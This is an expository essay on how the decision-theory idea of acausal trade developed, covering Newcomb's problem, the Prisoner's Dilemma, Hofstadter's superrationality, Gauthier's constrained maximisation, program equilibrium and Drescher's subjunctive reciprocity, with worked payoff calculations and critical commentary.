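# How the Idea of Acausal Trade Arose and Developed

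## The idea of acausal trade and the decision problems behind it

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of exchange between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other. Each agent does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its name and standard examples came from LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, between 2009 and 2012. The ideas behind it come mostly from two puzzles, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem, which mathematicians and philosophers had by then debated for decades.

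An exchange has to meet three conditions to count as acausal trade. First, the parties must have no causal contact, so nothing either one does physically affects the other. Second, each must be able to predict the other, at least roughly. The prediction need not rest on observation, since an agent might work out from general considerations what sorts of agents probably exist and how they would reason. Third, both parties must end up better off, each by its own standards, than if they had ignored each other. Between the two of them, the trade is then what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off.

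Suppose that one civilisation wants forests to exist and another wants music to exist, no matter where. The two will never communicate or exchange goods. If the first composes some music and the second plants some trees, each setting back its own aim only slightly, there may be more forest and more music overall than if each had pursued only its own aim. Each side benefits from what happens in a place it will never see, so an agent that cares only about its own surroundings has nothing to gain from this kind of trade.

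The *Acausal trade* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, calls acausal trade a "speculative form of cooperation". The adjective is fair, because nobody has observed a case. Neither party could check that the other had delivered, since a report of delivery would itself be causal contact.

### Causal isolation

Two parts of modern physics describe places that might be out of contact in the required sense. The simpler case is distance. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that a light signal from it could reach, a region physicists call the event's future light cone. A signal would eventually reach any place in a universe that did not expand, but the space between distant galaxies in ours stretches at an accelerating rate, so some signals never arrive. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord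 (2021) writes that a signal leaving Earth today can reach only places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers can see much further, because they see old light from regions that have since moved away. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies now visible are within our reach. Two places more than 62.9 billion light years apart can never affect each other, however soon after the Big Bang a signal set out.

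These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they may be wrong if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating. In the same model, the universe extends well beyond all of these limits, perhaps infinitely far, though whether anyone lives there is a separate question.

The second case comes from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes these branches as parallel worlds in the same space and time as ours. For practical purposes, people in one branch cannot signal to people in another. The interpretation is contested, but if it is right, it provides unusually convenient isolated partners. Two branches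 that split yesterday contain nearly the same people, who can therefore predict each other well, whereas a region beyond the light-cone limit may contain nobody who resembles us.

Isolation can also be temporary. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compares a game against a copy of oneself in the next room with the same game against a copy in the next universe. In both, the players decide without contact, but only the copies in adjoining rooms will meet afterwards. He reserves the phrase "fully acausal" for the second situation. Many of the older thought experiments are of the first sort, so their lessons may not hold when later writers apply them to the second.

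### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom may confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example that is more useful here because it is about exchange. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one. Each prefers the other's colour but would most like to have both caps. Each must decide, once and without knowing what the other does, whether to give their cap away or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

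| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

Game theorists call giving "cooperation" and keeping "defection". If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him in either case, which means it strictly dominates giving. The same is true for Rose, so by this reasoning both keep their caps and get 1 each. A swap would be a Pareto improvement, because each would get 2.

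People manage to exchange things by handing over the goods at the same moment, signing contracts, relying on courts, or dealing with each other often enough that a cheat suffers for it later. These safeguards are all causal, and acausal traders have none of them. The one-shot game rules out later dealings, and isolation rules out the rest. The players are left with only the payoff table, so any reason to cooperate must come from what each can infer about the other.

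### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make.

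| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. It weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
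- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

On this reckoning one box wins by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there. Since the choice has no influence on the contents, *p* is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two boxes are better by exactly $1,000 whatever *p* may be. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia, spells out the test behind this sum. Hold the world fixed up to the moment of choice, change only the act, and let events run forward. If the opaque box was empty, the agent who leaves the $1,000 behind goes home with nothing. (Forum writers usually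 call the predictor Omega, a name that recurs throughout the later discussions.)

Those who favour taking one box point out that people who do so end up rich. Causal theorists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the problem is an odd one that happens to reward irrationality. They also point to more ordinary cases. Suppose that a medical condition causes both an illness and a liking for some pleasant habit, and that the habit itself is harmless. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. Simple evidential reasoning still seems to recommend giving it up, which looks like a mistake. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the predictor's million resembles the illness in this example.

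### Playing against a copy of oneself

The two puzzles have the same structure. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis described two separated prisoners who can each take $1,000 or leave it. Each gets a million dollars if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and from each prisoner's point of view it is also Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction.

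Lewis reached this result by removing the inessential details from Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long as some process occurs whose outcome could serve as one. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. The most readily available replica of a person, though a poor one, is another person in the same predicament. An acausal trader needs all these simplifications, because its partner may live at any time and may never have formed a belief about this trader in particular.

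Suppose Bill plays the cap game against an exact copy of himself, with the colours reversed. Evidential reasoning favours giving, because his copy will almost certainly choose as he does, so he can expect 2 if he gives and 1 if he keeps. Causal reasoning favours keeping, because his choice does not affect his copy's, and keeping is worth 1 more whatever the copy does. Lewis accepted the causal conclusion, holding that it is rational to defect however alike the partners are and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

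John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thought that Lewis had laid out the case for cooperation but did not accept it. Leslie imagines a symmetrical universe in which he meets his double at what looks like a giant mirror. When he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He does not cause the second throw, but by throwing he can ensure that it happens. He calls this relation "quasi-causation" and argues that it is as good as causation for getting things done. He says the dominance argument wrongly treats the two players' choices as unconnected. Nobody would use that argument against an actor who nearly always succeeded in copying their movements, so he sees no reason to use it against an equally reliable replica.

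A causal theorist can reply that the actor moves because of what one does and the replica does not, and that this difference is what matters under CDT. Leslie's comparison shows how strange it feels to ignore a perfect correlation, but it does not show that correlation gives the same kind of reason as influence, and anyone not already inclined to think so can resist it. Under CDT, if one cannot influence a partner, no correlation with it, however close, can justify giving anything up on its account. The case for acausal trade therefore depends on EDT or some other rival to CDT, such as the updateless decision theory that the programmer Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009.

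### Precommitment

A well-known way for causal theorists to get the million is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one might later prefer not to perform. An agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor can cultivate a firm disposition to take one box. The predictor detects the disposition and fills the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this preparation can be rational under CDT, because it causes the million to be there, even though the later act of taking one box is still irrational under CDT.

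The manoeuvre works because the predictor examines the agent after the disposition has formed. It does not work with a partner beyond the light-cone limit. Such a partner may reason about what agents like Bill tend to do, but Bill's resolution cannot causally affect that reasoning, so a causal theorist will see no more point in making the resolution than in acting on it. Branches of a quantum multiverse are a partial exception. Before a split there is a single agent, whose resolutions affect both resulting branches, so even a causal theorist could have reason to adopt a policy of mutual help in advance.

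### Partners with different goals

An agent can predict a copy of itself more easily than any other partner, but a copy is often the least useful partner to trade with. Bill and his double have something to exchange because each wants a cap for himself. If both instead wanted the world to have as much forest as possible, no matter where, their interests would coincide and they would face no dilemma. Agents with impersonal aims like this can trade only if their aims differ. But the more two agents differ, the less reason either has to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's.

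In the cap game, a player loses 1 by giving and gains 2 if the other player gives. An evidential reasoner should therefore give only if doing so, compared with keeping, raises the probability that the other gives by more than one half. That requires a strong link between the two choices, which a copy would provide and a stranger probably would not. Lewis's prisoners each give up $1,000, while the partner's restraint is worth $1,000,000, so the probability needs to rise by only more than one in a thousand. A partner whose choice matches one's own just over 50.05 percent of the time is then enough to create the conflict between the two theories. Large gains can make up for a weak link but not for the lack of one, and with a stranger it is hard to tell which is the case.

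The link must also be the right kind. A copy of an agent helps it by doing the same thing. But if the forest-loving civilisation composed music and its partner did the same, the first civilisation would get no trees. It needs a correlation between two quite different acts that are alike in serving the other party's aims. To serve those aims, it must also work out what the other party wants, using only general reasoning about which agents are likely to exist.

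Rationality itself could provide the right kind of link. In a footnote, Lewis mentions the philosopher Lawrence Davis, who in 1977 considered prisoners who are alike only in that both are rational. If there is one correct way to reason about such a choice, two strangers who both reason that way will choose alike, however else they differ. Douglas Hofstadter popularized a similar idea in 1983, calling it superrationality.

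## Cooperation by similar reasoning, 1983 to 2004

Hofstadter, a researcher in artificial intelligence, was writing a monthly column for *Scientific American* at the time. His May 1983 column, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dealt with players who meet repeatedly and can therefore reward or punish each other. In the June column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he asked what rational players should do if they meet only once and can rely only on each other's rationality.

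### A Prisoner's Dilemma by post

Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty friends. Each had to reply with C for cooperate or D for defect, and that choice would serve as the person's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each from their encounter and two defectors $1 each. If the moves differed, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. The magazine put up the money. Hofstadter told the players to win as much as they could for themselves, whether or not others won more, and forbade them to confer.

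Fourteen people defected and six cooperated.

| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| **All 20 cooperate** | $57 | – |
| **19 cooperate, 1 defects** | $54 | $95 |
| **6 cooperate, 14 defect (the result)** | $15 | $43 |
| **All 20 defect** | – | $19 |

The defectors did much better than the cooperators, but each got $14 less than if everyone had cooperated. Still, if just one defector had switched to cooperating, that player would have received $3 from each of the six cooperators, or $18 in total, instead of $43.

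Most of the defectors gave some version of the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem, but concluded that he might as well treat the other answers as fixed, since his own would not affect them. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The cooperators' reasons disappointed Hofstadter almost as much. One had tossed a coin, another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better winning $3 by cooperating than winning a larger sum by defecting.

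Scott Buresh came closest to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was very accurate. He then worked out that defecting would earn him the most against that many cooperators, and defected. If he had kept using his own mind as a model of the others at this last step, he would have concluded that they were probably making the same calculation.

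The experiment shows that most bright people do not reach Hofstadter's answer unprompted, but it is a poor test of whether the answer is right. Hofstadter told the players in his letter that they were all about equally bright, but not that they would all rely on reason alone. He later wished he had added a paragraph saying so.

### The argument for superrationality

Hofstadter's argument starts from the claim that valid reasoning compels everyone equally. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without influencing each other. If reason alone settles what to do in the letter game, all twenty players will reach the same answer, because they all face the same situation. The only possible outcomes are therefore all C or all D. Each player gets $57 in the first and $19 in the second, so each should cooperate.

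Ordinary rationality is not enough for this. The players must also rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls players who rely on each other in this way superrational. He thinks the regress is easy to handle in practice, because a player only has to notice that the situation is symmetrical and that the others will notice it too.

He also explains why it is futile to hope to be the only defector. Suppose you and Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same evening. You are going to the better one and would love her to go to the other, because with her taste, her report would be almost as good as hearing it yourself. But since she shares your taste, she will also choose the better concert. In the same way, the more confident a player is that the others think as he does, the less he can expect them to cooperate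 while he defects.

### The causal reply

In 1979, Lewis had defended the same objection as Nagel, holding that a prisoner should defect however alike the two prisoners are. Lewis expected some readers to dismiss Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything about rational choice. He answered that Prisoner's Dilemmas are the same problem and are "deplorably common in real life".

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional. Those who take one box in Newcomb's problem are moved by an indicative: if I take one box, I will be a millionaire. Causal theorists are moved by a counterfactual: if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than if I took both. Both can be true. In the letter game, it may be true that if I choose C, the others will turn out to have chosen C, and also that if I had chosen D, their answers would have been the same.

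Hofstadter considers a version in which the other nineteen answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes. A player who thinks "whatever they have written, I do better with D" is assuming that the logic leading him to D is unrelated to the logic that led the others to their answers. Changing his mind does not alter the answers in the envelopes, but it should change what he expects them to be, just as a pupil who corrects 49 to 39 should now expect to see 39 on the other pupils' papers.

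This answer leaves intact the causal theorist's premise that the choice has no effect on the envelopes, and relies entirely on what the choice indicates. That makes it an evidential argument, which will not persuade anyone who thinks that only effects count. The comparison with arithmetic is also weaker than it looks, because the schoolgirl finds 39 by dividing, while Hofstadter's player reaches C by asking which answer they would like every player to give. A causal theorist can accept that the same answer is rational for everybody and say that it is D.

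Hofstadter's argument also has the problem that if reason compels every player to cooperate, then universal defection was never possible, and its $19 payoff is an odd reason to cooperate. He partly acknowledges this when he warns that the word "choice" is misleading here. The best defence is probably that a player who is still deliberating does not yet know which of the two outcomes is impossible, and so may treat both as open.

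Even for someone who accepts evidential reasoning, the argument works only if enough of the other players reason the same way. *Superrationality*, a 2006 post on the extropy-chat mailing list, points out that people do not find the argument convincing. Suppose that *m* of the other nineteen players will choose as you do because they think as you do, and that the rest will defect regardless. Cooperating then earns you 3*m* dollars and defecting earns you $19, so cooperating earns more only if *m* is at least seven. If six of the others will cooperate regardless, *m* must be at least nine, because you gain more by defecting against cooperators than against defectors. Among Hofstadter's actual friends, a superrational player would almost certainly have earned less by cooperating than by defecting.

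### A prize that only one player can claim

Superrational players do not always all do the same thing. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, an eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Anyone who sends a telegram within 48 hours will win a billion dollars, provided that nobody else sends one. The players may not communicate or share the prize. Nobody would win if all twenty concluded that they should send a telegram, or if all twenty concluded that they should not.

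The solution is for everyone to adopt the same random rule. If each player claims with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one claim is

20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^19.

The chance that exactly one player claims is highest when *p* = 1/20, which gives (19/20)^19, or about 38 percent. The chance that nobody claims is about 36 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 26 percent. Each player has a chance of just under 2 percent of winning the billion, compared with zero if all of them claimed or none did. With more players and *p* lowered to match, the chance of exactly one claim falls towards 1/*e*, just under 37 percent.

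Superrational players may also do best to choose at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, depending on the payoffs. If two players in Hofstadter's game each cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars. This is highest at *p* = 1, so they should always cooperate. If a lone defector got $10 instead of $5, the formula would be 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3. Superrational players would then defect a third of the time, because the occasional $10 would more than make up for the rounds in which they got less.

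One objection to the random rule is that a player whose die comes up wrong loses nothing by sending a telegram anyway. Hofstadter replies that someone who would do this never decided to abide by the die. The reply has force among superrational players, because if one would cheat after a bad roll, all would, and about nineteen unlucky players would send telegrams. But it requires each player to stick to a policy that was best before the roll, even when breaking it looks harmless afterwards. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory later made this a general principle.

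Hofstadter tried a similar game on the public. Anyone could enter his "Luring Lottery" as many times as they liked by writing a number on a postcard, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He estimated that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once if a particular face came up, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of these, 1,133 entered once, but others competed to define the largest number, which reduced the prize to practically nothing.

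Hofstadter also describes a case that shows how easily superrational cooperation could unravel. Bob Wolf, a logician, imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems the obvious choice until a player considers that someone else might waver. This makes him waver slightly, so he infers that the others are probably wavering too, and pushing soon seems the only safe course. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". It spreads through the same assumption that supports cooperation in the letter game, that others think as I do.

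### Leslie's double

In 1991 Leslie imagined a mirror universe in which his double throws a stone whenever he does, which leaves no doubt that the other player thinks alike. Leslie can see his double and bump into him, but he cannot enter the double's half of the universe, and each man's throw results from processes in his own brain. If Leslie wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to kill one in his own. Acausal traders also hope to use their actions where they are to get results in places they cannot reach. The double ensures Leslie's throws just as Leslie ensures the double's.

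Leslie then extends the idea to imperfect replicas, such as a computer model of you that matches your choices 92 percent of the time. The mismatches may come from irregular voltage or from the crudeness of the model, and Leslie sees no reason why this should affect what you ought to do. Quasi-causation, his word for the relation, therefore comes in degrees. He applies this to voting. One ballot will hardly ever decide a presidential election, but a Democrat who votes may quasi-cause hundreds of like-minded people to do the same. He admits a drawback, which is that some of the people who resemble the Democrat in their willingness to vote will be Republicans.

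Unlike simple evidential reasoning, Leslie's view gives you no reason to give up a harmless habit merely because it shares a cause with an illness. If a gene caused both smoking and a terrible disease, Leslie says, then by smoking you might quasi-cause your identical twin to smoke, but not to develop the disease. Quasi-causation holds between behaviours with similar causes and does not extend to the causes themselves.

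Leslie's restriction gives the sensible verdict about smoking, but he asserts it more than he argues for it. My throw is evidence about my double's throw only because it is evidence about the nature we share. If my throw can ensure what that nature produces in him, it is not obvious why it cannot ensure the nature itself. Anyone who wants to cooperate with replicas without giving up harmless pleasures needs a reason to draw the line where Leslie does.

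### Dispositions that others can read

The philosopher David Gauthier had taken a different approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His agents can partly see what others are like, so they do not have to assume that others are like them. He contrasts two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does its part in a joint plan if the plan is fair and it expects to do better that way than if everyone acted separately. With partners who will not do their part, it behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

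If everyone's disposition were visible, constraint would clearly pay. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two constrained maximisers would earn $3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would find nobody willing to cooperate with it and would earn $1. If dispositions were invisible, constraint would gain nothing. Gauthier thinks people are in between, or "translucent", and asks how good they must be at recognising each other. Let

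- *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population,
- *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and
- *q* the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of its own kind and gets exploited.

With Hofstadter's payoffs, a constrained maximiser can expect 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* dollars from an encounter, and a straightforward one can expect 1 + 4*rq*. Constraint therefore pays if

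*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

Constrained agents must be better at recognizing each other when they are rarer. Successful recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because it brings the highest utility an agent can practically get when dealing with others. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The second step is harder to accept, because it denies the distinction causal theorists draw between a precommitment and the act it leads to.

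His position also goes beyond evidential decision theory. Suppose Rose gives Bill her red cap before he decides whether to give her his blue one. His choice is no longer evidence about hers, so an evidential reasoner who wanted both caps would keep both. A constrained maximiser would hand over the blue cap as agreed. If Rose can see beforehand which kind of person Bill is, she will make the exchange only if he is a constrained maximiser.

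Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model and then argues that it has a flaw, because Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who enters a population of people who follow simple rules and are not rational actors. The inequality above treats *r* as a fact about the surroundings, but if everybody chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on their choices, and each person's best choice depends on *r*. In a population with no constrained maximisers, nobody would gain by becoming the first.

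Gauthier's approach fails with isolated partners because a disposition to constrain one's own choices helps only if others can detect it. Precommitment fails with them for the same reason.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) replaces translucent people with completely transparent programs. Each player writes a program to play for them, and a computer runs all the programs. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's example, both players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma use the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

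If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the unchanged program defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the player who deviated gets at most $1 instead of $3. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. This standard result in game theory does not require superrationality. A causal decision theorist can accept it because the text one player submits affects what the other player's program does.

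Tennenholtz credits Howard and Danielson with earlier discussions of conditional moves in the prisoner's dilemma. A later article by other writers, also titled *Program equilibrium*, describes how Howard showed in 1988 that a BASIC program could recognise an exact copy of itself. Tennenholtz added a general theorem for games with any finite number of players. Any outcome that the players' strategies can produce is the result of some program equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least the payoff that the others could hold that player down to by all acting against them. To reach such an outcome, all the players submit the same program text, which lists a part for each player and a punishment for anyone whose text differs.

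The shared text can therefore assign different acts to different players, so one party could plant trees while the other composes music. But the theorem permits many outcomes and gives no reason to choose one over another. In Hofstadter's game, where the minimum is $1 each, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. So are two copies of a program that has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate only 40 percent of the time, which gives the first player an average of $1.20 and the second $4.20. The players would need some way to agree on the exact text of a single program before submitting it, since an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. Later writers made the test less sensitive to such differences by having each program look for a proof that the other will cooperate.

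### Different goals without contact

Gauthier also allows for parties who want different things. He measures a party's concession as the proportion of the gain from its favourite acceptable plan that it would give up under the plan being discussed. The fair plan is the one that makes the largest concession as small as possible. His agents can reach such a plan by bargaining, just as Tennenholtz's programmers can agree on a text.

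Hofstadter's and Leslie's players can cooperate without bargaining or inspecting each other, but only because each can use itself as a model of the other. With a distant civilisation that had unfamiliar goals, a player would have no program to read and little similarity to rely on. None of these four writers describes a trade with such a civilisation.

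## Gary Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity, 2006

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) did not describe such a trade either, but he dropped the assumption, behind most of the earlier examples, that the person you help must be the person who helps you. He aimed to show that consciousness, choice and ethics can all exist in a purely mechanical universe, and the last third of the book deals with choice and ethics. He presented that part of the argument again in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, which a LessWrong reader transcribed.

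### Choice in a deterministic world

Drescher argues that choosing is not pointless, even if the laws of physics and the state of the universe long ago already settle everything that will happen. He imagines a simulated world whose program fixes every event, including the movements of an agent with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent works out what would happen if it went each way, prefers the fruit, and goes towards it. Drescher says that this process is choice. The agent was always going to reach the fruit, but only because it was always going to do this reasoning. Clark's 2006 review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes Drescher's comparison with a spinning motor. It would be silly to object that the motor "didn't really exert force, because the outcome was already predetermined".

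An agent that never steps off a cliff still has to consider what would be true if it did. Drescher calls the link between an act and what would then be true the subjunctive or "would be-if" relation. The link is usually causal, as when moving towards a piece of fruit causes the agent to get it, but Drescher argues that it does not have to be.

His example concerns a property, P, that the whole universe either had or lacked a billion years ago. It had P if the laws of physics, applied to its state at that moment, imply that Drescher's right hand is up now. Suppose he wants the universe to have had P. If he raises his hand, then it did have P. He has not changed the past or caused anything in it. But if he kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would be giving up something he wanted for no reason.

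The causal theorists' test, which holds the past fixed and changes only the act, gives a different answer. If Drescher's hand is down, the universe lacked P. On this test, if he had raised his hand, the universe would still have lacked P, and his hand would have gone up in breach of the laws. In a deterministic world, a different act requires either a different past or a broken law, and Drescher keeps the laws and lets the past vary. He mentions that Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have formal accounts of such conditionals, but doubts that they are the right ones for making choices.

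The example does not settle the matter, because P is only a roundabout description of where Drescher's hand is now. A causal theorist can grant that he has a say over P and still deny that he has any say over past facts that matter for their own sake. Newcomb's problem differs from the example because money is at stake.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Drescher's predictor takes a detailed snapshot of you and your surroundings and simulates what you will do, faster than real time. If you take only the opaque box, the snapshot must have been of someone who was going to do that, so the simulation will have shown it and the million will be in the box. This is the same link as in the hand-raising example, but here it involves a prize.

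People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem sometimes compare it to an exam that penalises rational people by giving marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that in Newcomb's problem you know about the rigging and can take it into account. This reply is too quick, because a student who knew the exam was rigged could cause a better mark by writing wrong answers. The dispute is over whether you have any reason to take only one box when doing so does not cause the reward.

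Drescher then makes both boxes transparent. The predictor simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the larger box. It puts the million there if you would take only that box, and leaves the box empty if you would take both. The prediction is therefore about what you would do in one situation, which may never arise. Suppose the predictor instead had to forecast what you would actually do, and you planned to take only the larger box if it was full and both if it was empty. Either forecast would then come true, so the rule would not determine whether to fill the box.

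Now suppose you see the million. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because you already know what is in the boxes and your choice provides no further evidence about it. Drescher says you should still take only the larger box. If you took both, the snapshot would have been of someone who takes both, and the larger box would have been empty, even though it is in fact full. He admits that this is shockingly counter-intuitive, but points out that people who accept it get the million, while people who reject it never see the million at all.

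Causal theorists can answer this defence as they answer Gauthier's. They can agree that it pays to be the sort of person who takes only one box, but maintain that once you can see the million, the best act is still to take both.

Drescher's reasoning also relies on a nearly perfect predictor. Suppose it errs once in a hundred times, and that everyone takes both boxes when the larger one is empty. Someone who would take only the full box can expect

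0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010,

while someone who would take both can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The first policy is still far better. But now a few people who take both boxes find the million and keep all the money, so someone looking at a full box can no longer be sure that it would have been empty if they were going to take both. The argument for leaving the $1,000 behind now depends on sticking to the policy that was best before they looked.

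### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to ethics

Drescher uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to make his argument without assuming determinism or superhuman predictors. In his version, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Both players can find the correct solution, and both know this. Drescher then argues, much as Hofstadter did, that each should cooperate for the sake of what the other, solving the same problem, would then do.

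Drescher acknowledged that he was relying on Hofstadter's assumption of superrationality. He hoped that a weaker link between the players' choices would be enough for ordinary people, but he knew of no satisfactory proof. This hope seems more reasonable with his payoffs than with many others. A player gives up $1 by cooperating and gains $99 if the other cooperates, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate if doing so raises the probability of the other's cooperation by just over one percentage point. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the probability would have to rise by more than 33 percentage points, and by even more if the other player was likely to cooperate anyway.

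A LessWrong reader thought the step from Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma was a fatal flaw, because the incentives differ. A predictor has no stake in the outcome, whereas a prisoner would profit from finding a way to defect while the other cooperates. Another participant answered that deciding to look for such a way might itself count as defecting. That is a good answer if the players really do reason alike, since both would then start looking, but it does not help a player who suspects that the other is slightly cleverer.

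Drescher's main addition is that the person you help need not be the person who helps you. Suppose Ann can help Bill, and Bill can help Rose, but Rose can do nothing for either of them. Bill's decision about Rose has the same form as Ann's decision about Bill. If Bill were to help Rose, then Ann, reasoning in the same way, would help Bill, even if she never learned what he did. Under subjunctive reciprocity, this gives Bill a reason to treat Rose well, although doing so does not cause others to treat him well.

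Drescher thinks Bill still has this reason to help Rose even if Ann has already helped him and he knows it. Bill is then in the position of someone who can see that a transparent box is full. He should help Rose because, if he were not going to, Ann would not have helped him. An evidential reasoner would disagree, since Bill already knows that Ann helped. Much of ordinary morality concerns people who have already received the benefits they are going to get, so the ethical argument depends heavily on its least intuitive step.

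The result resembles the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Clark points out that, unlike Kant, Drescher relies only on physical agents pursuing their goals. But an agent's reason to be good is then only as strong as its own stake in how others behave.

### Unequal power and unlike agents

Rose's inability to repay Bill does not weaken his reason to help her, because that reason depends on someone in Ann's position, who can benefit Bill and whose choice corresponds to his. A rich person can therefore have a reason to help a poor one if someone even richer, or stronger in some other way, faces a similar choice about the rich person.

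The argument gives a selfish ruler whom nobody can help or harm no reason to be kind. If the ruler is kind to their subjects, it may follow that other rulers in the same position would be kind to theirs, but a selfish ruler gains nothing from that. The transparent boxes do not supply a reason either. The person looking at the million has received something that would not be there if they were disposed to take both boxes, whereas the ruler's power may not depend on being kind. To have a reason to be kind, the ruler would have to give weight to a situation that never arose, in which the ruler was a subject and someone else was in charge. Drescher's talk does not extend the argument to such situations.

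The argument applies less clearly to recipients whose position the agent will never occupy. Every adult was once an infant who depended on other people, so an adult caring for an infant resembles Bill after Ann has helped him. No adult was ever a hen, so whether the argument extends to hens depends on how we describe the choice. If the choice is whether to help a weaker creature, it corresponds to many choices that have benefited the agent, but if it is whether a human should help a hen, it corresponds to none. The talk gives no rule for picking the right description, so an agent looking for an excuse not to help could always choose a narrow one.

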